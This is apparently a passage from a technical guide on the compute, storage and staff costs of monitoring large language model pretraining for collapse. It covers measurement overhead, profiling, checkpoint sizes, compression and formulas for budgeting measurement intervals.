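Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives measurement times from the pretraining of Beam, a language model with 501 billion weights, on 6,144 GPUs. The company's engineers tracked activation statistics, the gradient and weight norms of each layer, and the loss. With one collective operation per metric, the measurements took about 15 seconds per measured step. Measuring every 100 steps reduced the average to about 150 milliseconds per step, but a short event could go unrecorded between measurements.

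Reflection AI then packed measurements from many layers into large buffers and combined each buffer in a single operation. Each measured step now took about 1 second longer, so measuring every 10 steps added an average of 100 milliseconds per step. The engineers got ten times as many readings with two-thirds of the previous overhead. Measurement was 15 times faster per measured step, far below the 3,000-fold gain in the simplified example, probably in part because the packed messages were large enough for the transfer rate to matter.

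### Collecting measurements in the background

Training can also continue while another computer combines the measurements. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes this approach for a language model of the same name, which has 196 billion weights and was trained on 4,096 GPUs. The GPUs produced nearly 6 million messages per iteration, or about 1,500 each. Pausing training to combine them would have added several seconds to each iteration, roughly doubling its length.

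Instead, each process sent its measurements to a separate server and carried on training. The server waited until every process had signalled the end of the iteration, then combined and stored the values. This reduced the overhead to about 100 milliseconds per iteration.

Beam's average overhead was also about 100 milliseconds, but its engineers measured every tenth step, while StepFun measured every iteration. The two companies also recorded different metrics, so the similar averages don't show which system is more efficient.

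StepFun took detailed measurements and found problems that it would have missed with coarser ones. Most layers of its model contain 288 small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to eight of them. Some experts could die, with activations close to zero, while the router still sent them a normal share of tokens. In the deepest layers, the activations of one or two experts grew explosively, yet the training loss barely changed. This growth was clear from the ratio of the largest to the median activation norm in a layer.

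An average over the layer would have been much less sensitive, rising by only 34% when one expert's norm is 100 times that of each of the other 287. Recording one norm for each expert in all 42 such layers takes 12,096 numbers, or about 48 KB at 4 bytes each. The storage is trivial, but it is hard to collect the numbers from thousands of GPUs without delaying training.

### Performance profiling is a separate expense

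Many published overhead figures are for performance profiling, which records how long operations take and how busy the hardware is. Profiling can help engineers find a slow GPU, but it does not measure whether a network's outputs vary with its inputs, so a team looking only for collapse can usually leave it off.

Common profilers and timers can add 10–15% to training time, and their logs are too large to keep continuously. *FLARE* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard PyTorch profiler produced 5.5 GB of logs per training step for a 70-billion-weight Llama model on 512 GPUs, or 451 MB after compression. At the uncompressed rate, 100,000 steps would produce 550 TB.

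Their own system times only selected operations, and this added 0.43% to the time of language model training on 1,024 GPUs. It also detected a mistake in a 256-GPU run, where a developer had left on a profiling timer that repeatedly made the software wait for the GPUs to finish. Turning the timer off raised the share of the GPUs' computing capacity in use from 41.4% to 42.5%, a relative gain of 2.66%. Such a small loss is easy to miss in a cluster where training speed fluctuates.

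Engineers can also wait until something goes wrong to run a full profiler. Guan, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *EROICA* that profiling typically produces 100 MB per second for each GPU process, or 1 TB per second for 10,000 of them. When training slows down, their system profiles every process for about 20 seconds. Training then stops for about another 20 seconds while the software writes the data. Each process summarises its own log in about 30 KB, so 10,000 processes send only 300 MB for analysis.

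In Guan and colleagues' experience, slowdowns persist until someone fixes them, so a recording that starts after an alarm still contains the fault. The first stage of a collapse may be over by the time an alarm fires, so collapse monitoring also needs a buffer of earlier checkpoints.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

The percentage overhead of a measurement depends on how long the training step takes as well as how long the measurement takes. A measurement that adds 100 milliseconds slows a one-second step by 10% but a 20-second step by 0.5%. Measuring a tenth as often also cuts the average overhead to a tenth.

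The reported tests also differ in almost every other way. Nautiyal's 2.6% comes from short texts, small LoRA matrices and a setup with no communication between GPUs. Cui and colleagues' 0.43% covers the timing of operations across 1,024 GPUs and includes no gradient measurements. Engineers can't predict from either figure how much per-example gradients would slow Beam's pretraining. They can find out more reliably by timing a few hundred steps of their own run with logging on and off, alternating between the two so that changes in the machine's speed affect both.

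### Storage

The size of a record is the number of values stored in each recording, times the bytes per value, times the number of recordings. The table gives examples in decimal units. The 154 recordings match the number of checkpoints in the Pythia suite.

| Record | Size each time | Recordings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 scalars, 4 bytes each | 4 KB | 100,000 | 0.4 GB |
| 100,000 weights, 4 bytes each | 0.4 MB | 100,000 | 40 GB |
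| 1 billion weights, 2 bytes each | 2 GB | 154 | 308 GB |
| 1 billion weights, 2 bytes each | 2 GB | 100,000 | 200 TB |
| The same weights with Adam's state | 14 GB | 154 | 2.2 TB |
| The same weights with Adam's state | 14 GB | 100,000 | 1,400 TB |

A researcher can save data from every training step of a small network on an ordinary disk. For a network with a billion weights, the weights alone take up too much space to save at every step in most projects.

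Optimiser state makes checkpoints much larger. Training with 2-byte weights usually also keeps a more precise 4-byte copy of them. If Adam's two running averages take 4 bytes each, the total is 14 bytes per weight. Reflection AI saved a 7.7 TB checkpoint, or about 15 bytes per weight, every 250 steps while pretraining Beam. At that rate, keeping every checkpoint from 100,000 steps would take about 3,100 TB. A team can overwrite old checkpoints if it needs them only to recover from crashes, but it has to keep some to study a collapse.

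Probe-set outputs can also take up a lot of space. For a ten-class network, 500 inputs give 5,000 probabilities, or 20 KB. A language model with Beam's vocabulary gives about 152,000 probabilities at each position, so 500 texts of 100 tokens would take 30 GB per recording. Storing only the probability of the correct token reduces this to 200 KB, and storing one final answer for each text takes even less.

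Saving a large checkpoint doesn't have to delay training for long. Reflection AI's software copied the state from the GPUs into ordinary memory during the computation of the next step, and a separate process then wrote it to disk. The optimiser could not change any weights until the copy was complete, so no checkpoint mixed values from two steps. The company describes the effect on training time as negligible.

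### What compression saves

*BitSnap* (2025) saves one complete checkpoint, then stores only how later weights differ from it. For the optimiser's state, it sorts the values into clusters and replaces each with an approximate 8-bit value. On GPT models, this made the weights 16 times smaller and the optimiser's state half as large. Applied to the 14 GB checkpoint above, with the 4-byte copy counted as optimiser state, these ratios give

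2/16 + 12/2 = 6.1 GB.

The full checkpoint is only 2.3 times smaller, because most of it is optimiser state.

*BitSnap* records the differences with a bitmask. In the simplest version of such a scheme, one bit per weight marks whether the weight has changed, and the software stores new values only for the weights that have. For 2-byte weights, the mask alone takes a sixteenth of the original space, so a 16-fold saving is possible only if almost no weights have changed. If 10% have changed, the saving falls to about sixfold. Compression may therefore work less well when weights are changing quickly, as they can around a collapse.

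*An Efficient Compression of Deep Neural Network Checkpoints Based on Prediction and Context Modeling* (2025) points out that most earlier methods compressed only the weights, which are not enough to resume training correctly with Adam. The paper's method estimates how probable each stored value is and uses fewer bits for the more probable ones.

Replaying a training run exactly requires exact optimiser values, so a team can keep a few exact permanent checkpoints as starting points and heavily compress the rest.

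### Staff time

Reflection AI kept two people on call at all times, in 24-hour shifts. Over a 21.9-day run, that is about 1,050 person-hours on call, though far fewer hours of actual work. They logged every failure and its fix so later shifts could search for earlier cases.

Every added alarm can take up staff time, even if the measurement behind it takes almost no compute. If a team sets up 200 alarms and each goes off falsely once every 100 days, someone has to investigate two false alarms a day on average.

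Good records can also save staff time. Cui and colleagues report that teams needed 63.5% fewer collaborations on recurring slowdowns after using their system for a week. Before *EROICA*, Guan and colleagues often had to reproduce a customer's problem on a smaller system, which took days to months and sometimes failed. Both reports come from the systems' developers and concern slow training, so they do not show how much time a team would save diagnosing collapse.

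### Spending a fixed overhead budget

Suppose a training step takes T seconds without measurements, and the team accepts an overhead of b, such as 1%. A measurement that takes m seconds every k steps adds m/k seconds to the average step, so it fits the budget if

k ≥ m/(bT).

With five-second steps and a 1% budget, a 15-second measurement can run every 300 steps and a one-second measurement every 20.

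If several measurements share the budget, the team also has to decide how to divide it. An event that starts between two readings waits k/2 steps on average for the next one. Let wᵢ be the cost of each step of delay for measurement i. The team then wants to minimise Σ wᵢkᵢ/2 while keeping Σ mᵢ/kᵢ equal to bT. Using a Lagrange multiplier gives

kᵢ = √(mᵢ/wᵢ) × Σ √(mⱼwⱼ) ÷ (bT).

If detection delays are equally harmful for two measurements, and one takes 100 times as long as the other, it should run a tenth as often. Suppose a training step takes one second, measurement can add 2% to training time, and measuring the layer norms takes 0.04 seconds and the probe set 4 seconds. The formula gives intervals of 22 steps for the norms and 220 for the probe set. Running both every 202 steps would take the same total time, but changes in the norms would take about nine times as long to detect, while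 changes on the probe set would be detected only 8% faster.

The rule fails if the team must catch events shorter than the interval between measurements. The team then needs either a larger compute budget or a measurement that takes less compute. Storage also limits how often a team can save checkpoints. With 10 TB, it can keep 714 checkpoints of 14 GB each, or one every 140 steps in a run of 100,000.

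### Comparing the budget with a failed run

Let p be the chance that a run collapses and s the average share of a run's cost that the measurements save when one does. Ignoring storage and staff, the measurements pay for themselves if

b < ps.

If 5% of runs collapse and an alarm catches every collapse, saving 40% of a run each time, an overhead of up to 2% is worthwhile. The average saving must include the collapses that the alarm misses, though. The lunar-lander alarm caught only two of nine, and at that rate the limit falls to 0.44%. If only one run in 1,000 collapses, even a perfect alarm justifies an overhead of just 0.04% on these grounds.

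Instrumentation with a 1% overhead would add about 5 hours to Beam's 21.9-day pretraining run on 6,144 GPUs, or 32,000 GPU-hours. A collapse that destroyed half the run would waste about 11 days, so the instrumentation would save as much time as it used if it prevented one such loss in 50 runs.

Ordinary failures took up more time. The run restarted 103 times, and a typical restart took about an hour, including the time to regain full speed. After a planned relaunch for the last fifth of the steps, the share of time spent on useful training rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. Reflection AI had tuned the alarms and the checkpoint frequency, but it had also made other fixes, so the gain can't be credited to better monitoring alone.

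Frequent failures also justify frequent checkpoints. If training stops for c seconds at each save, saves are τ seconds apart and failures come every F seconds on average, the share of time lost to saving and repeated work is about

c/τ + τ/(2F).

The share of training time lost is lowest when the interval between saves is τ = √(2cF), where c is how long each save stops training and F is the average time between failures. Excluding 1.7 days when the cluster had other uses, Beam's run failed about every 4.7 hours. If each save stopped training for 10 seconds, the best interval would be about 10 minutes, and 3.4% of training time would be lost. Cutting the stop to 0.1 seconds would shorten the best interval to 58 seconds and reduce the loss to 0.34%. But saving 7.7 TB every 58 seconds requires a write speed of about 130 GB per second, so storage could limit how often the run saves before lost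 training time does.

Computation matters much less in small experiments. A 10% overhead adds six minutes to a one-hour run on one GPU, which may be less time than a researcher would spend deciding which measurements to leave out. If exact replay works, a light log may be enough, because repeating the run takes only another hour. On a large cluster, repeating 5% of runs in full would add an average of 5% to the computation per run. If stored checkpoints limit each replay to a tenth of the run, the average falls to 0.5%.
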